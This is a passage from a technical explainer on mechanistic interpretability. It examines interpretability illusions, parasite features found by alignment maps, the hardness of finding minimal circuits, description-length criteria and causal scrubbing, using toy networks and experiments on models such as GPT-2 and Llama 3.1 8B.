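This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector, the exchange gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes. (A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller.) The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues in this network either. Only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, and the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ becomes that direction once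 its disconnected part is removed. The diagonal therefore passes too, so we can't use this toy network to tell whether the test is sound.

Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the labels in this network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer gives the diagonal the role of $h_3$. But in GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They thought explanations should keep the two separate because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

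The two groups agreed about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They took the 4% to mean that DAS had found nothing in the MLP, and objected to using the fall in preference as the main measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers it to 0.5025, its preference has fallen by half but its behaviour hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects count when several components contribute to the same task, because three components that each shifted the preference by half would together reverse the answer.

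Makelov and colleagues had also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These directions changed the answer far more reliably, and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction only has to implement the uninteresting rule "give the source's answer" and probably works for no other facts.

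That criticism affects whether IIA can be trusted. In the name task, the suspicious direction worked on new inputs but had a very low IIA. In the facts task, the directions were effective, but nobody had tested them on new inputs. So neither experiment showed a linear map reaching a high IIA on new inputs for an algorithm that a real language model doesn't run. The dispute was partly cooperative, since Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the original paper's 2024 conference version.

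### Activations that no input produces

The three-neuron example works by putting the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Its natural states all have $h_2=0$, and the exchange sets $h_2$ to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, examines how common such states are and when they matter.

Interventions very commonly produce activations outside the natural region. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates between activations will eventually produce one outside the natural region unless that region is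 a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three popular methods, including a version of DAS, and found that it always exceeded the variation among the natural activations.

Divergence from natural activations can't be a reason to discard all the experiments, because an interchange intervention is useful for combining facts that no single input combines. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix and $Wv=0$, then adding $v$ to the activations $h$ changes nothing after that layer, since $W(h+v)=Wh$. A later layer may also respond only to the sign of an activation, so that an unnaturally large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one.

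They call it pernicious if it switches on a pathway the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. The output may then match the algorithm's prediction for reasons unrelated to how the network normally produces it. The intervention may also change the network's behaviour on inputs the experimenter hasn't tested.

Whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim being made. A change that has no effect on the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about what that layer computes but not a claim about the answer. This distinction narrows the earlier dispute. A dormant pathway supports the claim that a certain intervention controls GPT-2's output as well as any other pathway does, but it is irrelevant to a claim about how GPT-2 finds the name in an ordinary sentence.

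As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. A modified version also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present this as a first step, but the penalty wouldn't rule out a false variable whose altered activations resemble those the network produces on other inputs.

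### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe false variables, called parasite features, that can have this property. An alignment map creates a parasite feature by joining a direction that separates inputs (the discriminative direction) to an unrelated direction that changes the output (the steering direction). The discriminative direction may carry real information that the network uses for some other purpose, and the network may use the steering direction all the time. The illusion of Makelov and colleagues is the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant.

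They introduce the idea with a thought experiment. English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. They take a language model that handles number correctly and add one neuron whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

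Now consider the false rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Suppose the layer also has a number direction, and the model writes "are" when the activation along it is positive. With gender as the first coordinate and number as the second, let the states be (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", both singular. An exchange along the diagonal (1, 1), with the man as base and the woman as source, moves the state to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". In the opposite exchange, the state becomes (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is".

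So gender appears to control the verb, even though the map is only a rotation and the extra neuron does nothing in the model. Real models also contain many directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, although nobody has added neurons to them for this purpose.

### When a linear map can create one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three conditions. Let the discriminative direction $D$ and the steering direction $S$ be non-parallel unit vectors.

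1. *Steerability.* There is a threshold $\delta_S$ such that activations above $\delta_S$ along $S$ give one output and activations below $-\delta_S$ give the other.
2. *Discrimination.* There is a threshold $\delta_D$ such that inputs for which the variable is true lie above $\delta_D$ along $D$, and the rest lie below $-\delta_D$.
3. *Sufficient separation.* The two classes are far enough apart along $D$, compared with the variation within each class.

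To make the third condition exact, let $\sigma$ be the largest difference along $D$ between two inputs of the same class. Let $m$ be the largest distance of any natural activation from zero along $S$, and $g$ the smallest distance of any natural activation from a steering threshold. The condition is

$$\frac{g}{\sigma}>\frac{m+\delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}.$$

The formula for a linear exchange shows why. The map moves the base along $S$ by $\kappa$ times the difference between source and base along $D$, and training can choose $\kappa$. If source and base are in different classes, this difference is more than $2\delta_D$, and the movement must carry even the most distant activation past the opposite threshold, so we need $2\delta_D\kappa\ge m+\delta_S$. If they are in the same class, the difference is at most $\sigma$, and the movement must not cross a threshold, so we need $\sigma\kappa<g$. The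 third condition guarantees that some $\kappa$ satisfies both inequalities.

For example, let $\delta_D=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\delta_S=1$, and let all natural activations lie between −3 and −2 along $S$. Then $m=3$ and $g=1$, so $\kappa$ can be anything between 2 and 5. With $\kappa=3$, an exchange between a false base and a true source moves the base by more than 6, so even a base at −3 ends up beyond 3. An exchange within a class moves the base by at most 0.6.

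These conditions do not require the network to connect $D$ with $S$. The theorem holds even when the directions are at right angles and concern unrelated properties. The authors call such variables unfaithful mainly because the test accepts any two directions with suitable geometry, whatever the network does with them.

Beyond the three conditions, the proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answer matches the algorithm's, because an exchange within a class leaves that answer unchanged. An algorithm that solves the network's task meets this requirement, but the gender rule doesn't. Under that rule, an exchange between two feminine subjects should give "are", but the model still writes "is". The construction therefore controls the verb when the genders differ, but it doesn't give a complete causal abstraction of the gender rule.

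The proof needs stricter conditions for rotations, because they can't amplify a difference. A rotation measures and moves along the same direction, here the diagonal between $D$ and $S$. (The paper's proof uses $D-S$, which pushes the output the wrong way, but replacing it with $D+S$ fixes the proof.) The exchange then moves the base along $S$ by half the difference along $D$ plus half the difference along $S$. For this to be enough, $\delta_D$ must exceed $m+\delta_S$, and the variation within classes along $D$ and $S$ together must be less than $2g$. In the example above, $\delta_D$ would have to be greater than 4 instead of 1. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but the proof shows that they can still fail.

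### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1B

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies another linear map to the first two coordinates, which allows some stretching. They exchanged only the first coordinate. They worked in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

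In one experiment, researchers tested the false gender rule in Pythia-1B, a model that handles both kinds of English agreement correctly. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. The more flexible maps gave a subject's gender strong control over the verb in many layers. Rotations also had some effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

They repeated the experiment in two other models and measured the effect as a change in the log-odds of the two verb forms. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so the rotation did just as well. A change of 2.5 multiplies the odds of the target form over the other by about 12.

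No researcher would propose this rule, so finding it does no harm in itself. But it shows that a linear map can find strong control even when the model doesn't implement the rule. This is more worrying when an algorithm sounds right, because researchers could mistake it for the one the model runs.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

People add two-digit numbers by adding the ones, carrying 1 to the tens if the sum exceeds 9, and then adding the tens. Mueller and colleagues (2025) proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods that language models might do the same. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, an interchange intervention should be able to change it. With "27 and 64" as the base and "18 and 11" as the source, copying the carry variable from the source, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

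Llama gets more than 99% of these sums right, but rotations can't align it with the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, does so with high accuracy on 1,000 test items. By the usual standard, this would count as a discovery, because the algorithm is plausible, the map is linear, the model is capable and the alignment works on new inputs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues doubted it and examined the two coordinates that the alignment map had found. They moved test prompts to points all over the plane defined by these coordinates and recorded how each move changed the answer. These outputs can be plotted on the plane, along with where the prompts naturally lie.

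For the carry, the prompts formed two clean clusters, one with a carry and one without, but both lay in a region of the plane where moving a prompt had no effect on the answer. The answer went up or down by 10 only elsewhere in the plane. The line between the clusters was at right angles to the line along which the answer changed.

A simplified example shows how the exchange uses this layout. In it, prompts without a carry lie at (−1, 1) and prompts with a carry lie at (1, −1), while the answer rises by 10 near (1, 1) and falls by 10 near (−1, −1).

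| Base | Source | Coordinates copied | New position | Change in answer | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry (−1, 1) | Carry (1, −1) | First only | (1, 1) | +10 | +10 |
| Carry (1, −1) | No carry (−1, 1) | First only | (−1, −1) | −10 | −10 |
| No carry (−1, 1) | Carry (1, −1) | Both | (1, −1) | None | +10 |

Copying only the first coordinate moves the prompt to a corner where no prompt of either kind naturally lies, and the answer changes as predicted. Copying both moves the prompt exactly where prompts with a carry lie, but the answer doesn't change. If Llama read the carry from this plane, copying both should have changed the answer. In the GPT-2 experiment with the whole MLP, exchanging more of the activations also removed the effect.

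This diagnostic is useful only if genuine variables produce a different result. As a control, the authors trained the same type of map on the real rule that a subject's number determines its verb's number. Singular and plural prompts each lay inside the region for their own verb form, and the direction that separated them could also be the one that changed the output. The control covers only one task in one model, so it shows that the diagnostic can recognise a genuine variable but not how often it would be wrong.

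They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by the wrong amount. A carry variable that controls the tens digit should change the answer by 10, but maps that used it to change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9 succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. These rules are arithmetically false, so their success greatly weakens the evidence for the correct rule. In another task, a review's topic controlled whether Llama judged it positive or negative, although the adjectives should have decided that. Changing the topic between food and entertainment made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

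### What removing the subspace can show

If Llama needs the two coordinates in order to add, its accuracy should fall without them. The authors removed them from the residual stream at that layer, and accuracy went from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random pairs of dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop from removing the learned plane is slightly larger than we would expect from that spread, but far smaller than we would expect if the model had lost the carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that always assumed there was none would get about 45% of random sums wrong.

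This result is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the plane alone, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the plane at all. The paper notes that language models can compensate for missing components, so a component the model normally uses might seem unnecessary when it is removed. Llama may also keep copies of the carry elsewhere. The same test wouldn't work in the gender experiment, because the model never follows the gender rule, so removing a component couldn't lower its accuracy on that rule.

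Several kinds of evidence therefore count against the carry variable, and the map of outputs is the most direct. To call the variable parasitic, we must also judge that its two directions are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define "unrelated" in general, but they suggest that two directions qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the data and if moving along one doesn't affect how the other controls the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer don't, because arithmetic connects them. For the carry variable, the claim is only that Llama doesn't connect the two through this plane. Llama might still represent the carry in another form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

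### A unique explanation can still be false

Restricting the map to linear functions was supposed to help with identifiability by leaving fewer algorithms that fit. Parasite features show a separate problem, which is that an algorithm can fit and still be false. Alice's and Bob's algorithms both fit, and neither is obviously false. The carry variable could be an example of the reverse, where only one algorithm fits but it is false. If the benchmark's algorithm were the only one that passed in Llama, it would be identifiable under those standards, even though the prompts would still lie in a region of the plane where moving them changes nothing.

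The failures can occur together, because each pair of directions with suitable geometry adds another algorithm that passes the test. A stricter rule for choosing among these algorithms would help only if one of them were true. With rotations, the test rejected the carry variable in Llama, which was probably the right result for that plane, but it would also have rejected the variable if Llama stored the carry nonlinearly.

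## Does preferring the simplest explanation leave only one?

When several explanations pass the same tests, a natural response is to choose the simplest. For neural networks, "simplest" can mean at least four things:

- *The smallest circuit.* No circuit that passes has fewer components.
- *An irreducible circuit.* Removing any part of the circuit, however large or small, makes it fail.
- *The shortest algorithm.* No algorithm that fits has a shorter description.
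- *The least complex alignment map.* No simpler map makes any algorithm fit.

These standards can favour different explanations, and each can produce ties.

### Small circuits and irreducible circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare standards for circuits using a toy network with six nodes. Write $\oplus$ for XOR. The nodes are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0,$$

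and the output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, so the network simply outputs $x_2$. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and takes the XOR of those alone. It passes if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs, which 16 of the 64 possible subsets do.

| Standard | Requirement, besides passing | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal makes the circuit fail | 16 |
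| Locally minimal | Removing any single node makes it fail | 8 |
| Subset-minimal (irreducible) | Removing any set of nodes makes it fail | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal (smallest) | No passing circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is locally minimal, because it fails if we remove any one node. But we can remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, since they cancel. The five irreducible circuits are $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Each pair computes $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)$, which is a different way of getting $x_2$ from the one $\{v_1\}$ uses.

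Criteria for circuits in language models have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit for the name task should be faithful, complete and minimal. Niels and Iván showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can meet all three criteria even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

The six-node network has only one smallest circuit, $\{v_1\}$, but it is a poor description of how the network works. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, transferring $v_2$ changes the output from 1 to 0. If the network used only $v_1$, the output would not change.

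The smallest circuit isn't always unique either. In the four-neuron XOR network, no single neuron passes, but the sum circuit and the difference circuit both pass with two neurons each. Chen and colleagues argue that near-ties are unavoidable in large models. Suppose 40 connections each add a fixed amount to the score for the right answer. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten of them. If we divide the range of possible totals into a million equal steps, each step contains about 848 choices on average. The model's answer changes only when the total crosses a threshold, so choices with nearly equal totals usually give the same answer. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this, assuming that the connections' effects roughly add up.

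They also object to benchmarks that reward the smallest circuit that performs well, because these presuppose a single minimal mechanism. The smallest circuit also depends on the accuracy required, as their three- and 11-connection circuits for the name task showed.

In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, sparsity did not single out one explanation, because their 159 perfect assignments for one XOR network were already minimal. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether training small networks to be sparse makes a unique circuit more likely. The methods included L1 regularisation, which penalises the total absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them to 0, and orthogonalisation, which discourages overlap between weight vectors. Both were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit.

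### Why researchers can't list the minimal circuits

Checking whether a minimal circuit is unique requires searching for others, and the number of candidates doubles with each component added to the network. A set of 300 neurons has about $2\times10^{90}$ subsets. A search might not have to check them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the problem are intractable in general.

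The basic problem is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. If the circuit must work on all inputs, the problem falls in a class that researchers believe is even harder. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless problems that researchers consider intractable can also be solved efficiently.

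Counting circuits is also hard, even when counting only minimal ones. So a researcher who has found a minimal circuit has no efficient general way to learn whether there are others, or how many.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find, at least for a single input. Suppose we remove a network's components in a fixed order. The full network passes and the empty one fails, so some single removal must turn a pass into a failure. Testing the network with half the components removed shows which half of the order must contain such a removal. Repeating this within that half locates a removal after about ten tests for 1,000 components. The circuit left just before that removal has one component known to matter, but it may also have many that don't.

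Practical methods make similar compromises. ACDC, a widely used method by Conmy and colleagues (2023), goes through the connections one at a time, removing each one if doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues point out that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it considers the components. Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order of the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

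Testing components one at a time can also hide what they do together. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core connections from the full model, accuracy was still at least 99.8%, but when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. Anyone who tested the connections only separately would have concluded that the model needed none of them.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also note that the single-input version can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists.

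### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues developed methods that prove a circuit minimal under certain conditions. The main condition is monotonicity, which means adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The six-node network violates it because $\{v_1\}$ passes and $\{v_1,v_2\}$ fails. When the condition holds, removing components one at a time always leads to an irreducible circuit.

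They achieve monotonicity by making the test stricter. The circuit has to match the network across a continuous region of inputs, whichever values the components outside the circuit take from those they could have in such a region, including a mix of values from different inputs. Verification software then proves that the circuit passes.

To find the smallest circuit, they look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of components of which every passing circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest collection of components that includes a member of each blocking set. If that collection itself passes, it is a smallest circuit.

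One experiment compared the proof with ordinary tests on sampled inputs, using a small network for handwritten digits. The circuits found by sampling had 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19.2% of them matched the network throughout the region. All the certified circuits matched it there, and they had 15.8 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each to find, compared with 0.3 seconds for sampling.

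A proof that a circuit is minimal doesn't show that it is unique, but allowing mixtures can remove ties. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs one can delete from a decision system without changing its decisions. If every combination of input values is possible, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep, made up of every input that can change the decision while the others stay fixed. Ties can arise when some combinations never occur. For example, if two sensors always agree, keeping either one is enough.

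The same reasoning applies to neurons in one layer, since their activations are the inputs to the rest of the network. In the four-neuron XOR network, $h_1$ alone determines the answer on ordinary inputs: the answer is yes when $h_1$ is 1 and no when it is 0 or 2. $h_3$ and $h_4$ together also determine the answer. But if each neuron can take its value from a different input, each can change the answer by itself, so the only sufficient set contains all four. This removes the tie without giving a simpler explanation, and the result depends on states that no input produces.

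Simas gives the example of a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary to preserve them for every combination of block values.

### The length of an algorithm

Counting components is a crude way to measure simplicity. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight. A circuit with a single connection could therefore need a very long description.

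Description length measures simplicity directly. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines it as the number of bits needed to send an explanation to someone else, and treats the shorter of two explanations as better if all else is equal. Length is therefore useful only for choosing between algorithms that explain the same things. For example, the shortest algorithm for XOR may be the single rule "answer yes if exactly one input is 1". It has no intermediate variables, so no intervention on the hidden layers can contradict it, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches its answer.

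Even then, which algorithm is simplest can depend on the language used to describe it. Alice's algorithm for XOR computes "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$" and joins them with OR. Bob's computes "at least one" and "not both" and joins them with AND. If each algorithm keeps its own intermediate variables, the number of gates it needs depends on which gates the language provides.

| Gates in the language | Alice | Bob |
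|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 5 | 4 |
| AND, OR, NOT and "$x$ but not $y$" | 3 | 4 |
| AND, OR, NOT and "not both" | 4 | 3 |

The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that it is at least as short as any computable measure of description length, up to an additive constant. The constant arises because one can always switch languages by adding a translator of fixed length. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but Alice's and Bob's algorithms differ by only one gate, so the choice of language can easily change which one counts as simpler.

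### Charging for the map

An explanation of a network includes both an algorithm and an alignment map, which specifies where the algorithm's variables are in the network. Both descriptions have to count towards the explanation's complexity. Otherwise a researcher could choose a very short algorithm and put all the complexity into the map.

The XOR network with a copying layer shows how we might count the bits in an explanation. The numbers are illustrative, since they depend on a code made up for this example. Suppose the language has AND, OR and NOT gates. Describing a gate takes 2 bits for its type and 3 bits for each input, so AND and OR take 8 bits each and NOT takes 5.

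One candidate computes $v=a\text{ AND }b$ and returns $(a\text{ OR }b)\text{ AND NOT }v$. It needs the eight-row lookup table from the discussion of Theorem 1. Each row contains two activations between 0 and 4, which take 3 bits each. The other candidate is Alice's algorithm, whose two variables are the two neurons in the second layer. Naming one of the network's four hidden neurons takes 2 bits.

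| Explanation | Algorithm | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v=a\text{ AND }b$, with a lookup table | 29 bits | 48 bits | 77 bits |
| Alice's algorithm, with one neuron per variable | 34 bits | 4 bits | 38 bits |

The first candidate has the shorter algorithm, but its total description is much longer than the other's once we include the map. The network's ordinary behaviour determines the first four rows of the table, but even if we leave those rows out of the first candidate's total, it is 53 bits, compared with 38 for the other candidate.

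The gap widens with more inputs. A lookup table may need a separate entry for every combination of base and source, so 1,000 prompts could require almost a million entries. A single direction in a layer of 768 activations takes 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, however many prompts there are. Including the map's description length when measuring simplicity therefore works well against the maps in the proof of Theorem 1.

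Preferring the simplest explanation does much less to rule out parasite features. The map used to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. The linear map adds only four numbers, which is negligible next to the description of a rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yet the rotation alone could not fit the carry, while the two steps together could.

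### Accuracy against complexity

Simpler maps usually fit less well, so the least complex map that fits at all may still make many errors. An accuracy-complexity curve shows the best IIA that maps can reach at each level of complexity. It starts with a map that leaves the neurons as they are and ends where Theorem 1 guarantees a perfect score, if its assumptions hold.

Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use either And-Or or And-Or-And, and linear maps separated the built-in algorithm from its rival much better than nonlinear maps did. This supports preferring simple maps, but the training had put the algorithm's variables into fixed sets of neurons, which guaranteed that a simple map would work. A network that learns its own algorithm may store the variables in a more complicated way.

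To use the curve in other cases, we need to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. The principle of minimum description length offers an exchange rate. It selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$|H|+|D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data when one already has the hypothesis. Here, $H$ would be the algorithm with its map, and the second term would be the cost of listing the interventions where it fails.

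Suppose the answers are yes or no and a map has an IIA of 0.98 on 1,000 interventions. Identifying one intervention among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing the 20 failures takes about 200 bits. A perfect map that was 10,000 bits longer would give a longer total description. With 100,000 interventions, listing the 2,000 failures would take about 17 bits each, or 34,000 bits, and the perfect map would give the shorter total. The best point on the curve therefore moves towards complex maps as the researcher runs more interventions, although the network hasn't changed.

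Complexity also has no single scale. Sutter and colleagues varied the number of layers in the map, its width, and the number of coordinates for each variable. On the hierarchical equality task, a one-layer nonlinear map scored higher when they increased either its width or the number of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how many extra coordinates add as much complexity as an extra layer.

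Researchers also disagree about what to describe. Some methods look for a short description of a network's activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead splits the network's weights into a sum of components and tries to use as few as possible on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which takes a similar approach, acknowledges that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for the real goal, a short description of the computation.

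Because there is no agreed measure, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and examining the trade-off otherwise.

### Do trained networks favour simple solutions?

So far, simplicity has been a rule for choosing between explanations, but it would also be evidence about the network if training tended to produce simple solutions. Training often includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates, in its title, the smallest possible size of a network's weights with the length of the shortest program. If something like this holds for ordinary training, a network that has learned a task well is more likely to contain a compact procedure than a table of special cases.

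A network may follow a simple algorithm except for an occasional error, and a description that includes the error is more accurate but more complicated. Geiger and colleagues suggest that attributing simpler algorithms to networks as a general practice may still lead to better predictions.

However, preferring small weights doesn't always leave only one mechanism. For example, a ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, has a sum of squared weights of 2. Two copies whose weights are all $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, can replace it without changing the function, because each contributes half as much as the original. The sum of squared weights is still $4\times\tfrac12=2$, so weight decay penalises both versions equally. L1 regularisation penalises the two copies more, since the sum of absolute weights rises from 2 to about 2.83, but in the workshop experiments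 it was only weakly associated with uniqueness.

Language models seem to run complicated procedures. Bayat Makou and colleagues review evidence of backup attention heads, which contribute more when researchers remove the main ones. They also review evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time. Other studies they cite found models that ran more than one algorithm for the same task. In such a model, the simplest explanation that reproduces the answers may describe only one of the algorithms.

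In the four-neuron XOR network, for example, the full description includes both the sum circuit and the difference circuit, so it is longer than a description of either one. Minimum description length therefore wrongly favours a single circuit when the data contain only the network's ordinary answers. Once the data also include enough interchange interventions, encoding the errors of the one-circuit description takes more bits than describing the missing circuit, and minimum description length favours the full description.

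## Which further tests can separate algorithms that fit the same interventions?

We can rank the explanations that pass a test by simplicity, but a stricter test might leave fewer to rank. A test's strictness depends on which inputs and interventions it includes. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a model of five variables.

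### Two inputs that always agree

The model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one output, $X_5$. Each of the other variables copies the one before it:

$$X_1\to X_3\to X_5,\qquad X_2\to X_4$$

The model only ever receives (0, 0) or (1, 1), so its two inputs always match, but only $X_1$ affects the output.

The proposed algorithm is a chain of copies, $Y_1\to Y_2\to Y_3$. Suppose we correctly match $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$, but wrongly match the algorithm's input $Y_1$ with $X_2$. The usual test doesn't reveal the mistake. On the input (0, 0), setting $Y_2$ to 1 puts the algorithm in the state (0, 1, 1). Setting $X_3$ to 1 puts the model in the state (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), where $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are also (0, 1, 1). The other cases agree too, and they would agree equally well if we matched $Y_1$ with $X_1$ instead.

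The interventions find the right intermediate variable, because setting $X_4$ never changes the output. But they can't show which input the output depends on. If the model received (1, 0), it would output 1, while the algorithm that reads $X_2$ would output 0.

One reader replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, since for any network and any list of tested inputs, one can construct a second network that matches it on the list but differs on one further input. The post's author agreed but said the puzzle was mainly about explanation. Even if the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ never differ, the algorithm attributes the output to the wrong one. Another reader suggested adding the condition $X_1=X_2$ to the explanation. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make it a good account of the mechanism.

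The author suspects a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, but the example shows only that this test leaves out an experiment that would expose the mistake. Overwriting $X_2$ alone would show that the output doesn't change. Such experiments can be hard to arrange. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

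### Changing several variables at once

Researchers often transfer one variable at a time, which can miss a difference between two algorithms. Suppose a network copies a single input bit to four neurons and answers yes if at least three of them are on. A rival description has the same four variables but answers yes if at least two are on. Both give the right answer for either input.

Transferring one neuron between the two inputs leaves either one or three neurons on, and the descriptions agree in both cases. Transferring two neurons together leaves two on, and the rival description then predicts yes, but the network outputs no. Language models also have this kind of redundancy, as in the three core connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

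Constructive abstraction already requires joint interventions, because Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define it as a match for interventions on every set of the algorithm's variables. In practice, an experimenter can try only a sample of these, since 1,000 prompts give $10^{15}$ combinations of one base and four separate sources.

Joint interventions don't separate Alice's algorithm for XOR from Bob's, because each student can set both quantities independently and still get the predicted answers. Joint interventions also don't exclude the maps in Theorem 1, because the theorem covers exchanges of several variables.

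### Accounting for the whole network

An explanation also implies that everything it leaves out is irrelevant. A researcher can test this by replacing the activations of the omitted parts with those from randomly chosen inputs and checking whether the network's answer changes. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method by Chan and colleagues, uses such replacements.

Someone might report that the four-neuron XOR network uses only the sum circuit. Replacing $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from each possible input tests this claim on 16 combinations of base and source. In four of them, the network gives the wrong answer because the difference circuit outputs yes even though the base inputs are equal. A description that includes both circuits correctly predicts all 16 outputs.

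The test also exposes the misleading direction in the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, where the hidden layer $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ is $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. If the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ carried the input to the output, replacing $h_3$ would not affect the output, but it does.

Random replacement can only detect activity that varies across inputs, though. Neuron $h_2$ is 0 on every input, so replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, even though the output would respond if $h_2$ changed. Alice's and Bob's algorithms also both pass the test, because each accounts for everything that affects the output. An unrestricted alignment map can let an algorithm pass most versions of the test too. Theorem 1 allows an algorithm to include a variable that its last step ignores, and the map can keep exchanges of that variable from affecting the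 output.

### Removing a part

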